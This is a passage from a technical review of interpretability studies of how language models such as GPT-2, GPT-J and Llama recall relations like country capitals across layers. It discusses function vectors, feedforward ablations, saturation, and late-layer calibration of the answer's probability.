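Xia and Kalita repeated the comparison with other relations. Across 14 relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, the matrix without an offset reproduced 90 per cent of GPT-J's predictions, while purely additive formulas failed. Offsets mattered more for relations based on meaning. In Llama-7B, an additive formula reproduced 45 per cent of predictions about the colours of things, compared with 19 per cent for the matrix alone.

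This could help to explain why the past-tense vector so rarely puts the right verb first. It doesn't explain why uppercasing, which also changes only a word's form, gives the best transplant results. The two kinds of experiment also differ in how much the vector has to do. An offset from the subject's own position has to replace both argument formation and function application, whereas $o_{\text{city}}$ acts on a stream in which attention heads have already made "China" the leading word. The offset's failure therefore isn't strong evidence against $o_{\text{city}}$ applying the function.

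### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, also transplanted a vector that makes a model perform a task, but they took it from attention heads. They ran GPT-J on prompts with ten solved examples and averaged each head's output at the last position. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer revealed the task. As the model ran on these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the original prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

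The ten heads with the largest effects across many tasks form a set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues added this vector once, at the last position of prompts without examples, after layer 9 of GPT-J's 28. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and accuracy on the capitals task reached 83.2 per cent. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the capitals vector it names Amsterdam.

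These figures are not directly comparable with the 21.3 per cent for $o_{\text{city}}$. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples, which excludes countries for which it can't recall the answer. They also averaged over many prompts, while $o_{\text{city}}$ comes from one.

More importantly, the two kinds of vector work at different layers. Function vectors are most effective in the early and middle layers, and their effect falls to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. Todd and colleagues contrast this with $o_{\text{city}}$, which works in late layers and has little or no effect in early ones. A vector that directly raised the scores of the right words should still work near the end, because the residual stream would carry it to the unembedding matrix. Function vectors don't work there, so they seem to depend on later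 layers to carry out the task.

Antonyms provide a separate argument. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ turned each word into its opposite. Then

$$u_{\text{big}} + v = u_{\text{small}}, \qquad u_{\text{small}} + v = u_{\text{big}}$$

Adding the equations gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ would have to be zero. Yet the function vector for antonyms is a single vector that works on 48.2 per cent of words, so it can't be acting as a fixed offset between words.

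The antonym argument doesn't apply to capitals, which map in one direction only. A further experiment suggests that a general push towards capital names produces much of the effect there. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that matched a function vector only in the 100 words it most favours when decoded. The substitute scored 4.8 per cent for antonyms and 58.1 per cent for capitals, where the original scored 83.2. The substitute had no information about which country the prompt would contain, although after layer 9 the model still had most of its layers in which to use the substitute. The capitals score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. A substitute that matched the whole decoded vocabulary scored lower, at 29.0 per cent, which is hard to explain if the effect depends on the decoded words.

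Todd and colleagues also made the comparison between cities that is missing for $o_{\text{city}}$. For two countries, the table gives the change in log probability after they added the capitals vector.

| Token | Prompt about South Africa | Prompt about Syria |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the capital | +4.7 ("Pret") | +4.9 ("Damascus") |
| "London" | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| "Moscow" | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| "Paris" | +1.0 | +2.1 |

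The correct capital rises much more than other capitals, so the function vector does more than raise every capital equally. On the South Africa prompt, the capital's odds against "London" improve by a factor of $e^{3.4}$, or about 30. But the next largest gains on that prompt are for the beginnings of Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley, and "Aleppo" and "Raqqa" rise by about 4 on the Syria prompt. In these examples, the vector selects cities in the right country more clearly than it selects the capital. Merullo and colleagues could apply the same comparison to $o_{\text{city}}$.

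Function vectors also offer some evidence that choosing the argument and transforming it are separable. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists of countries and wanted the capital of the last one. They built a vector for this task from three others:

$$\text{last capital} = \text{last copy} + \text{first capital} - \text{first copy}$$

"First copy" means repeating the first item in the list, and the other names follow the same pattern. If position and transformation are independent parts of a vector, the sum should keep "last" and "capital" and cancel the rest. The combined vector was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a function vector taken directly from the task and 32 per cent for ordinary prompting with ten examples. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, however, the direct vector scored 73 per cent and the combined one 37. Vectors for other tasks, such as translating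 the last word into French, combined poorly in every model.

Models probably use the heads behind function vectors in normal operation too. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) cites an argument by Yin and Steinhardt that learning from solved examples depends more on these heads than on heads that copy exact tokens.

Both vectors could belong to one computation. In the Poland prompt, heads like those in $\mathcal{A}$ could extract the task of naming a capital from the France example. This signal would reach the last position in the early or middle layers, and the late feedforward layers would respond by writing something like $o_{\text{city}}$. To test this, researchers could add a function vector to a nonsense prompt and check whether layer 19 then produces an update similar to the saved one.

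### Transplants in newer models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly move the relation or the argument at earlier layers, as Agarwal and Nadaf did, rather than a late feedforward update. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) compresses the instruction "Give me the capital city of a country I name:" into one vector. When this vector replaced a placeholder token's vector at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model produced the right capital in 85.1 per cent of cases. The countries came from the training split, and the researchers had tuned the vector's construction by hand. The same construction reached only about 5.9 per cent in the chat-formatted version of the model. Like Nadaf's steering vectors, this one seems to carry an instruction rather than an answer.

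Researchers can also transplant the argument instead of the relation. *STEM* (2026) reports an example from a transformer with additional embedding modules. The prompt asked for the capital of the United States, but the researchers replaced the country's vectors in those modules with vectors for the United Kingdom, and the model described London. This supports the idea that a model can apply the same relation to a substituted argument, but it doesn't identify the layer that applies it.

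*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) changes both, by suppressing the components for the country or relation in the prompt and amplifying those for another. Changing the relation worked in 23 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of relations. Capitalisation did worst, because the model usually gave the right word without the capital letter, whereas uppercasing did best in the transplants of Merullo and colleagues. The two methods act on different parts of the model, and the 2025 paper suggests that attention heads capture some relations better than the components it manipulated.

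Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, come closest to the language of the original claim, but they don't repeat the transplant. They tested whether the vector $a$ at an answer in the prompt is a weighted sum of the vector $q$ at the query word, such as a country, and the vector $s$ at the separator between them:

$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma$$

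They fitted this equation separately along each of the 30 directions in which a model's vectors vary most. In the best directions, it explained 89 to 99 per cent of the variation for capitals in six models, compared with 1 or 2 per cent after they shuffled the answers.

As a causal test, Lee and Vijayan changed the vector at the last separator in five middle layers of four models. They doubled its component along the three directions where the equation fitted best, or made a change of the same size along the three where it fitted worst. On prompts about capitals, the first change altered the answer in 72 to 100 per cent of cases and the second in 0 to 25 per cent. The chosen directions clearly matter, but an altered answer can be anything, including a wrong city or a word that isn't a city. A transplant has to produce a particular new answer, which is much less likely to happen by accident.

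In the word arithmetic of Feucht and colleagues, the result had to be closer to the correct capital than to any other word in the task, including the other capitals. The GPT-2 transplant lacks this comparison. However, Feucht and colleagues measured distances between stored vectors and never put the result back into the model, so their experiment tests whether the geometry would allow such an update, not whether the model uses one.

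### Answers that already stand in the prompt

To find out when a model needs feedforward updates like the transplanted one, Merullo and colleagues compared abstractive tasks with extractive tasks. In an abstractive task, the answer is not in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from training. In an extractive task, the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

Changing the case of one letter in a coloured-objects prompt determines whether the task is extractive, meaning that the answer appears in the prompt. If the solved example's answer is "Silver", the model should reply "Brown", which doesn't occur in the prompt, but if it is "silver", the model should reply "brown", which does. Merullo and colleagues made the capital-cities task extractive by stating the relevant capitals at the start of the prompt.

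On extractive prompts, the X-shaped pattern disappears. In one example, the prompt for GPT-2 Medium included a statement that the capital of Poland is Warsaw before the question. The top token was "St" at layers 14 and 15 and "Warsaw" from layer 16 onwards, and "Poland" was never the top token. In the abstractive version, which omits this statement, "Warsaw" replaced "Poland" three layers later, at layer 19, as in the original trace. The copying heads in layers 15 to 18 might copy "Warsaw" when it is in the prompt and "Poland" when it is not.

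### Removing feedforward layers

If the late feedforward layers apply the function, removing them should damage abstractive answers much more than extractive ones. Merullo and colleagues removed the feedforward layers from the top down, one sixth of the total at a time, and left the attention heads in place.

The clearest figures are for BLOOM on coloured objects. Removing 24 of its 70 feedforward layers (39 billion parameters) lowered extractive accuracy by 17 per cent and abstractive accuracy by 73 per cent, to 1 per cent. The falls must be in percentage points, because a relative fall of 73 per cent that ended at 1 per cent would imply an initial accuracy of less than 4 per cent, on a graph whose scale runs to 80. Abstractive accuracy therefore fell from about 74 per cent to 1 per cent. Merullo and colleagues found the same contrast in the other models they tested, most pronounced in the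 larger ones.

The extractive prompts control for general damage. Removing a third of the feedforward layers gives every later attention head an input unlike anything it received in training, which could ruin the model's output on any task. The modest fall on extractive prompts shows that the model can still use the question to find the right object and copy its colour.

This is also relevant to the transplant experiment, which lacked a control that set the updates to zero. A prompt that repeats "table mug free China" is extractive, because the expected next word already appears in it, so the model should still produce "China" when its late feedforward layers add nothing. This makes it more likely that the saved vector raised "Beijing", rather than the removal of the original updates.

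Task difficulty is a possible confound. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that stating the capital in the prompt makes the question much easier, and any kind of damage may reduce performance more on a harder task. The coloured-objects comparison is fairer because the prompts are almost identical, but the abstractive version still requires an additional step. Removing late attention heads while keeping the feedforward layers would help test this. If that harmed extractive answers more than abstractive ones, difficulty alone could not explain both results.

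The errors would also be more informative than the accuracy, which counts all wrong answers the same. A model that has completed argument formation but can't apply the function should answer "brown" instead of "Brown", and "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". If it produced unrelated words, the removed layers would be doing more than applying the function.

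## Saturation: what the last layers do after the answer leads

In the Poland trace, "Warsaw" takes first place at layer 19, and four more layers follow. In 2022, Geva and colleagues defined a saturation event as the update, at the settling layer $l$, that moves the model's eventual prediction into first place for good. Merullo and colleagues later made the stronger claim that the model stops updating the vector, which would require $x^{k} = x^{l}$ for every later layer $k$.

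### Stopping the computation early

The narrow meaning of saturation is enough for early exit, which saves computation by skipping the remaining layers once the top word has settled. But a model in use has not yet run those layers, so something in the current layer has to indicate that the top word will not change.

Geva and colleagues looked for that signal in the feedforward layers. They clustered a model's stored output vectors by similarity, then recorded which clusters supplied the ten largest components at each layer when the top word had settled and when it had not. On new text, the model stops at the first layer whose clusters look more like the settled cases. In WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, this rule matched the full model's prediction 94.1 per cent of the time and skipped 20 per cent of the layers. Classifiers trained directly on the residual stream did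 about as well.

They chose WikiLM because stopping early saves less computation in GPT-2. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the size used for the Poland trace, the final top word did not settle into first place until the last layer in 34 per cent of 10,000 examples, and until one of the last three layers in 58 per cent. Only about 37 per cent had settled by the twentieth layer, where "Warsaw" takes the lead. So on ordinary text, this model usually has a shorter saturation stage than in the Poland trace, and often has none.

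The same study found that the late layers remain active. In the last two layers of GPT-2, some of the largest feedforward components strongly lowered the score of the leading word, while others raised words that were very unlikely to begin with. A one-in-a-billion word is still far from first place when its probability is multiplied by a thousand. Geva and colleagues suggest that these "saturation vectors" pass the prediction along without changing the top words. The vectors were mostly active when the input was at most three tokens long or the next word was easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

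### First place with a falling probability

Lv and colleagues object to the idea of saturation. In GPT-2 Small, the probabilities of both the country and the capital drop at the end of the layer stack. This happens with zero, one or two solved examples in the prompt, although the drop is smaller with examples. They conclude that Merullo and colleagues missed the drop by plotting ranks instead of probabilities.

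Both observations can be true of the same prompt. If $z_w$ is the decoded logit of word $w$, the probability of the answer $y$ depends on its lead over every other word in the vocabulary:

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{w \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_w)}}$$

The answer stays ranked first as long as its lead $z_y - z_w$ over every other word $w$ is positive. Its probability can still fall if the logits of many unlikely words rise at once. In the following invented example, the last layer adds 2 to the logits of 10,000 other words and changes nothing else.

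| | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | 10 | 63% | 10 | 22% |
| "Poland" | 8 | 9% | 8 | 3% |
| Each of 10,000 other words | 0 | 0.003% | 2 | 0.007% |
| The other words together | | 29% | | 75% |

"Warsaw" has a reciprocal rank of 1 throughout, yet loses almost two thirds of its probability. "Poland" loses the same fraction of its probability. The two probabilities also fall together in GPT-2 Small.

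The evidence that the capital stays first is weaker than the example suggests. Lv and colleagues do not report the capital's rank, and without a solved example GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a safe word such as "not". Merullo and colleagues average only over prompts that the model answered correctly, which excludes every prompt on which a late layer pushed the capital out of first place. Late layers can replace the leading word. In their trace without the France example, "Poland" is first at layer 22 and "The" is first at layer 23.

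Saturation is therefore accurate only as a claim about how tokens rank. On prompts that the model answers correctly, the answer often becomes the top-ranked token several layers before the end and stays there. The late layers still change the probabilities considerably, so the model has not stopped updating.

### What lowers the capital in GPT-2 Small

The drop in GPT-2 Small happens mostly in layer 11, the last one, and Lv and colleagues attribute it to both sublayers.

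Most of the layer's 12 attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. Lv and colleagues decoded what these heads write after reading the first position. Some produced very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, while others produced letters and word fragments, although earlier researchers had taken this attention pattern as a sign that a head is idle. Blocking any single head made little difference, so Lv and colleagues suspected that many heads dilute the capital together.

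To test this, they restricted the heads to attending only to the last position. With this restriction, the capital's probability after the attention sublayer was 31.68 per cent instead of 13.41 per cent. It had been 32 per cent at the end of layer 10, so the restriction removed almost all of the drop caused by attention.

The feedforward layer then lowers the capital's probability further. Lv and colleagues approximated the layer's output with the regression they had used for earlier layers, then subtracted the fitted constant vector from the stream. This raised the capital's final probability to 25.93 per cent. The paper gives the starting probability as 5.53 per cent in the main text and 15.51 per cent in the appendix. Most likely, 5.53 is the normal output and 15.51 is the output with the heads already restricted, because the main text describes both interventions together and the appendix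 describes only the subtraction. On that reading, the figures are as follows.

| Run | After attention in layer 11 | After the feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.41% | 5.53% |
| Heads restricted | 31.68% | 15.51% |
| Heads restricted, constant subtracted | 31.68% | 25.93% |

If we treat the averages as one prompt, attention cuts the capital's odds to about a third of their previous value in the normal run, and the feedforward layer then divides them by 2.6. A model that exited early, after layer 10, would skip both steps and give the capital a probability of 32 per cent instead of 5.53. The difference matters little if the user always takes the top word, but a good deal if the next word is sampled from the probabilities, as is common.

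Heads restricted to attending only to the last position still produce output, which complicates the attention result. The residual stream at that position already contains the country and the capital, and the heads may copy some of this information back into it. This copying could explain part of the rise. Setting the heads' output to zero would separate it from the effect of blocking attention to earlier positions.

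As for the feedforward layer, Lv and colleagues propose that its constant pushes the stream towards an "average" token. If $f_w$ is the frequency of word $w$ in text like GPT-2's training data, the average token is

$$\bar{u} = \sum_w f_w\, u_w$$

In GPT-2 Small the cosine between the constant and $\bar{u}$ is 0.933, which is very high for 768 dimensions but does not alone explain why the capital falls. If all the unembedding vectors share a large component, $\bar{u}$ consists mostly of that component, and adding it raises every word's logit by about the same amount, which has little effect on the softmax probabilities. For the capital to fall, the constant has to raise the logits of frequent words relative to the capital's, so the more relevant direction is $\bar{u} - u_{\text{capital}}$. When Lv and colleagues projected the constant onto the plane of these two vectors, its cosine with that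 direction was 0.976 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 Large. Random directions in a plane exceed these values about 7 and 27 per cent of the time, respectively. For GPT-2 Small, the model with the best evidence for the drop, they call the cosine "relatively small" and give no figure.

The subtraction shows that the constant lowers the capital in GPT-2 Small, but not that it does so by favouring frequent words. Lv and colleagues themselves call the average-token hypothesis "anecdotal".

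### Llama-2 and the effect of chat training

Lv and colleagues also found the late drop in OPT-1.3B, and in GPT-2 Small on prompts about products and their developers. Only the feedforward half of the mechanism, which they call universal, appears in Llama-2-7B. In that model, the last layer's 32 attention heads together raise the capital's probability, and only one of them, L31H8, attends mainly to the first token. The last feedforward layer still lowers the capital's probability, and subtracting the layer's constant reduces this effect here too.

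Without a solved example, the base version of Llama-2-7B assigns the capital a final probability of 29.11 per cent, and the chat version assigns it 76.60 per cent. Lv and colleagues suggest that chat training may have weakened the suppression, since people who ask about a capital want its name. The final probabilities can't confirm this, because the chat version could also have made the capital more likely in earlier layers and then suppressed it as much as the base version does. Comparing the capital's logit before and after the last feedforward layer in both versions would distinguish these explanations.

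### Overconfidence or calibration

Lv and colleagues explain the drop as a defence against overconfidence, like the hedging suggested for the heads that suppress names. The training penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Mixing in common words in the last layers avoids the largest penalties.

The same penalty supports a plainer explanation. "The capital of France is" often continues with something other than "Paris", for example "located on the Seine" or "not". Suppose that "Paris" follows in a fraction $q$ of cases. Ignoring how the model divides the rest among other words, its average loss is

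$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. With $q = 0.3$, the loss is 1.19 at $p = 0.8$, 0.61 at $p = 0.3$ and 0.93 at $p = 0.05$. Lowering the probability of "Paris" reduces the loss only until it reaches 0.3, and lowering it further raises the loss again. A well-trained model should therefore end near $q$ even if it has no doubt that Paris is the capital. This is calibration, in the sense that the probabilities match how often each word follows.

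Some of the evidence about the drop fits calibration better than a defence against overconfidence, a phrase that suggests the model holds back an answer it would otherwise give. The drop is largest on prompts that leave the form of the continuation open. When Lv and colleagues changed the wording to "X's capital is", "located" became the top word at layer 9 on almost every prompt, and the country's peak probability fell from about 50 to 5 per cent. Adding solved examples removed the difference between the two wordings. These changes altered how likely a capital's name was to come next, while the capital itself stayed the same.

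The smaller drop with solved examples is weaker evidence, because arithmetic may explain it. In the normal run without examples, the last layer divides the capital's odds by about 8. The same division would lower a word's probability from 99 per cent to only 92 per cent. So even a last layer that treated all prompts alike would seem to suppress very confident predictions less.

The probability at layer 10 also may not reflect the model's real confidence, because training never tested the model's predictions without the last layer. If layer 11 adds common words on nearly every prompt, training can leave the stream after layer 10 tilted too far towards specific words, since the last layer corrects this. The tuned lens adjusts for such an average contribution, so it should show a smaller drop than early decoding, though Lv and colleagues did not try it.

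Subtracting the constant while the model reads ordinary text would directly test whether the last layer calibrates the output. If it does, the average loss should rise, even though the subtraction makes the model give more probability to capitals on the test prompts. Lv and colleagues report only the gain on their recall prompts. Until someone measures the loss, calibration is the better explanation because it accounts for the drop without assuming a special mechanism against confident answers.

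### How long the answer leads

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* concentrates on the layers before saturation, where early guesses, mostly very common words, give way to words that suit the context, but it also indicates how many layers remain once the answer leads. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer becomes the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. That leaves about five layers of saturation for the first token and about twenty for the third. This makes sense for an answer such as "New York City", because "City" is nearly certain once "New York" is in the prompt.

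These are the layers at which each token first reached the top, though a token can later lose its place. The pattern was similar when the researchers instead recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks. They used the tuned lens, which may detect an answer somewhat earlier than plain early decoding does.

Averaging over multiple-choice questions can easily exaggerate the point at which a model commits to an answer. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets. They tracked how the models ranked the labels A to D against one another, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Their "hard decision layer" is the layer where the average rank of the model's final choice rises most.

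In Qwen3-4B this is layer 25 of 36, and little changes afterwards. On QASC, a dataset of science questions, the model's final choice has an average rank of 1.04 at that layer, and accuracy rises only from 70 to 72 per cent by the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B it is layer 18 of 32 on QASC, where the average rank is 1.42. Since ranks run from 1 to 4, a different label must still be ahead on between 14 and 42 per cent of questions. Accuracy then rises from 59 to 74 per cent. Llama's accuracy also rises by 14 and 17 points on two other datasets, but falls by 9 points on the fourth.

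So Llama's decision layer is not a saturation event for many of the questions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that developers could remove up to 44 per cent of Llama's layers and keep competitive accuracy, but judging by these numbers, the loss of accuracy would be substantial. How much the late layers revise the answer also depends on the format. Qwen gains 2 points after its decision layer when the labels are A to D, and 20 points when they are i to iv.

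### What changes behind the leading word

After the top word settles, the words ranked below it keep changing. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the saturation event to these lower ranks. The second rank, for example, saturates when the word in second place no longer changes. They decoded GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news text, keeping only cases in which the top word had settled within the first 85 per cent of the layers. On average, the ranks settled in order, from the first to the fifth.

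They interpret this as a series of tasks, in which the model determines one word, fixes it, and switches to the next in rank. Given a layer's vector, a simple classifier identified which rank the model was settling with 91 per cent accuracy, against 20 per cent by chance. In 200 pairs of tokens with the same predicted next word, they moved a vector from a run that had settled early into one that settled late. The second run usually settled at once if the vector came from the saturation layer or a later one, but almost never did if it came from an earlier layer.

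The order also appeared, up to the fourth rank, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, which suggests a simpler cause. When many scores are random, the highest ones are further apart than the rest. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected gap between first and second place is about twice the gap between second and third. Later layers that add small changes will therefore disturb the lower ranks for longer, even if no layer is specialized for choosing a second word. The transfer experiment doesn't rule this out. If a vector's top word stayed on top through the remaining layers in one run, it will probably stay on top when nearly the same layers process the vector in another.

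The runner-up words still carry useful information. When GPT-2 XL's top word was wrong, its second choice was right 32 per cent of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, compared with 17 per cent if it settled only at the last layer. Words that settle early may belong to easier passages, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra layers improved the second choice.

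Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer partly undoes the one before in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the outputs of neighbouring layers. This could also explain late updates, but the effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the late drop in the capital's probability in that model.

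Looped models come closest to what Merullo and colleagues describe. They pass the residual stream through the same block of layers many times. If the block returns exactly the vector it received, the stream has reached a fixed point and further passes change nothing. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared the stream on each pass with its state after 128 passes, using school-level maths problems. Three of four models quickly approached a fixed point, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Even at a fixed point, the layers inside the block can still change the vector, which goes through the same cycle on every pass and returns to its starting value at the end.

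## Which relations, prompts and models show the pattern

Capitals, uppercasing and past tenses all showed the three stages, and in each of these relations different arguments normally have different answers. Merullo and colleagues then decoded GPT-2 Medium on six more relations, including one that maps words to hypernyms (broader terms, such as "animal" for "dog").

| Relation | One-to-one? | GPT-2 Medium's accuracy | Does the argument rise first? |
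|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Yes | – | Yes |
| Lower case to upper case | Yes | – | Yes |
| Present to past tense | Yes | – | Yes |
| Adjective to its "un-" form | Yes | 12.0% | Yes |
| Verb to third-person form | Yes | 22.4% | Yes |
| Noun to plural | Yes | 51.6% | Mostly not |
| Word to hypernym | No | 30.4% | No |
| Country to language | No | 71.2% | No |
| Person to nationality | No | 73.2% | No |

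In the nationality, language and hypernym relations, the answer reaches first place without the argument rising before it. None of these relations is one-to-one, since many people share a nationality, many countries share a language, and "dog" has several hypernyms and shares each of them with other words. This suggests that the pattern is specific to one-to-one relations.

Plurals don't fit, and the preprint is inconsistent about them. The text lists them among the relations that show the pattern, but a figure caption describes the result as "mostly negative". The classification matters because there are so few relations. The claim came from the first three tasks, so the six added ones are the fairer test. If plurals count as a success, three of the six show the pattern, and the probability that all three would be one-to-one by chance is 1 in 20. If plurals count as a failure, two show it,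 and the probability that both would be one-to-one by chance is 1 in 5.

Among the six added relations, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy is a better guide to which ones show the pattern than the type of relation is. The pattern appears in the two relations with the lowest accuracy and is absent, or mostly absent, in the other four. This split would occur by chance one time in 15. Perhaps the pattern occurs in relations that are hard for the model. Its usual mistake on these may be to repeat the argument, for example "happy" instead of "unhappy", and the argument would then be a strong competitor even on prompts that the model gets right. A list of the model's wrong answers would test this.

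The low accuracies also mean that the curves average few prompts, because they include only those answered correctly. All six accuracies are multiples of 0.4 per cent, which suggests 250 prompts per relation. If so, the curves average 30 prompts for "un-" adjectives and 183 for nationality.

A third way to divide the relations is by whether they change only a word's form. Five of the six one-to-one relations do, for example by adding an ending, a prefix or a capital letter. The three relations that don't show the pattern all depend on meaning or on facts about the world. Capital cities are the only factual relation that shows the pattern, so they are the only evidence in the table that the pattern depends on a relation being one-to-one rather than on it changing only a word's form.

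Individual prompts can also depart from the average in either direction. In another GPT-2 Medium trace, which ends in "Brown", the top token is "white" at layers 17 and 18 and "Brown" from layer 19. The switch happens at the same layer as in the Poland trace, but the lower-case "brown" is never the top token. It may have ranked close behind "white", in which case its reciprocal rank would still be high.

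### Shared answers and vector addition

Word2vec arithmetic gives a reason to expect trouble with shared answers. Suppose one offset $d$ led from every country to its language. Mexico and Peru share Spanish, so

$$u_{\text{Mexico}} + d = u_{\text{Spanish}} = u_{\text{Peru}} + d$$

which would require "Mexico" and "Peru" to have identical vectors. A country with two official languages causes the opposite problem, because adding $d$ to one vector gives only one result.

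The equality doesn't have to be exact, however, because "Spanish" only has to rank above "Mexico" and above the other languages after the update. If "Spanish" already ranks above "Polish" in the stream that contains "Mexico", a general shift from countries to languages is enough, and the same shift works for Peru.

The derivation also concerns the wrong stage. It implies that function application should be difficult, but the three failing relations fail earlier, at argument formation, because the argument doesn't rise. An attention head could copy "Mexico" to the last position regardless of how many countries speak Spanish.

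A formula with a matrix can give "Mexico" and "Peru" the same answer, since the matrix can remove the difference between them. But the matrix formula of Hernandez and colleagues fails in many cases where models recall the relation accurately, so the type of relation evidently affects more than whether addition alone is enough.

The language task offers a better comparison than the nine relations do, because the wording and the kind of knowledge are the same for every country. Some of its answers, such as Spanish, are correct for many countries, while others, such as Polish and Japanese, are correct mainly for one. Researchers could plot the two groups separately, although they would still have to match them for accuracy. If shared answers prevent argument formation, "Poland" should appear before "Polish", but "Mexico" should not appear before "Spanish".

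### Products and their developers

In the second task of Lv and colleagues, the model has to name the company that developed a product. Each of the 14 products in the data, which include the iPhone and the Game Boy, has a different developer. This makes the relation one-to-one in the data, although it is many-to-one in the world, where companies such as Microsoft and Google have each developed many products.

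The relation in the world is probably the relevant one for GPT-2 Small, because the model learned about products and companies from its training text, not from the 14 pairs a researcher chose. The task could therefore provide a counterexample to the one-to-one rule if the product's name appeared before the developer's.

Lv and colleagues do not report a rise in the product's name before the developer's name emerges at layer 8. L10H0, the head they identify as copying the product, acts too late to have supplied the product by then. The argument may therefore not come first in this relation, though another head could have carried the product earlier. Names such as "GTX1060" and "VirtualBox" also split into several tokens, so the curve for the first token may not represent the whole name well.

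### Wording and solved examples

The same relation can look different when only the word order changes. In GPT-2 Small, replacing "the capital of X is" with "X's capital is" lowers the country's probability at layer 9 from about 50 to 5 per cent, a loss of about 2.9 logits relative to all other words combined.

With both wordings, the country and its capital become noticeable at layer 9, the capital overtakes the country at layer 10, and L9H8 and L10H0 are important. But with the new wording, a list of top tokens would show "located" at layer 9 and no argument formation, while a comparison of the country with its capital would still show the capital overtaking the country.

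Lv and colleagues think the new wording makes the model's prediction of what kind of word should follow less certain. Another possibility is that the country's own vector differs. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the vector at the country can reflect the question in "the capital of X is" but not in "X's capital is", where "capital" comes after the country.

Solved examples remove the difference between the two wordings, but they don't settle which explanation is right. An earlier "France's capital is Paris" indicates that a city name should follow, and it also gives the relation before the new country appears. A prompt such as "X's capital is the city of" would be more informative because it strongly favours a city's name while keeping the country first and giving no example.

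Solved examples in the prompt also make the country and the capital noticeable earlier in GPT-2 Small, at layer 8 instead of layer 9. Lv and colleagues trace this to two heads that become more influential with examples. L8H11 carries the country to the last position, and L8H6 attends to the capital in the example, which may indicate that the answer should be a city.

GPT-2 Medium shows a larger shift on the Poland question. "Poland" takes first place at layer 15 with the France example and at layer 18 without it. The choice of example seems to matter less than its presence. When Merullo and colleagues used Somalia and Mogadishu instead of France and Paris, "Poland" and "Warsaw" took first place at the same layers as before.

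In the trace without an example, "The" rather than "Warsaw" replaces "Poland", so argument formation can occur at a position where the model is not about to name the capital. The model may have begun to recall the capital before the form of the answer changed the next word, or "Poland" may have risen only because it is likely in any reply to the question.

Tracing the model a few tokens later would help to decide between these. Once it has generated "The capital of Poland is", the prompt is almost the same as in the experiments on GPT-2 Small, where the country and then the capital rise at the final "is". If "Poland" leads at both the colon and "is", but "Warsaw" follows only at "is", then the rise of "Poland" at the colon was not a step towards predicting the next word.

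### Where the answer takes over

Merullo and colleagues claim that function application happens about two thirds of the way through the layers. The table below lists depths for checking this claim, where depth is the percentage of layers completed by the end of a given layer. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 10 of 12 is the eleventh layer and has a depth of 92 per cent.

| Model | Layers | Prompts | Layer at which the answer takes over | Depth |
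|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | Capitals, no example | 10 | 92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | Developers, no example | 8 | 75% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | Capitals, no example | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | Poland, one example | 19 | 83% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | Capitals, no example | 22 (first crossing) or 27 (clear separation) | 64% or 78% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Three original tasks, one example | – | About two thirds |
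| GPT-J | 28 | Three original tasks, one example | – | About two thirds |
| BLOOM | 70 | Three original tasks, one example | – | About two thirds |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | England, no example | After 20, if at all | Over 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | Capitals, no example | 19 (first push) or 22 (country falls, capital rises) | 63% or 72% |

The figure of two thirds for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and BLOOM is the paper's general description, not a measurement for each model.

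The point where the answer overtakes the argument is better described as falling in the middle to late layers than at a fixed proportion of a model's depth. In the cleanest comparison, Lv and colleagues tested three GPT-2 models on capitals without examples in the prompt. The capital overtakes the country at 92 per cent of the depth in the smallest model and at 67 and 64 per cent in the other two. One layer of GPT-2 Small is about 8 per cent of its depth, so rounding to whole layers can't explain a gap of 25 points.

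The task matters as well as model size. In GPT-2 Small, developers emerge two layers before capitals take over, a difference of 17 points.

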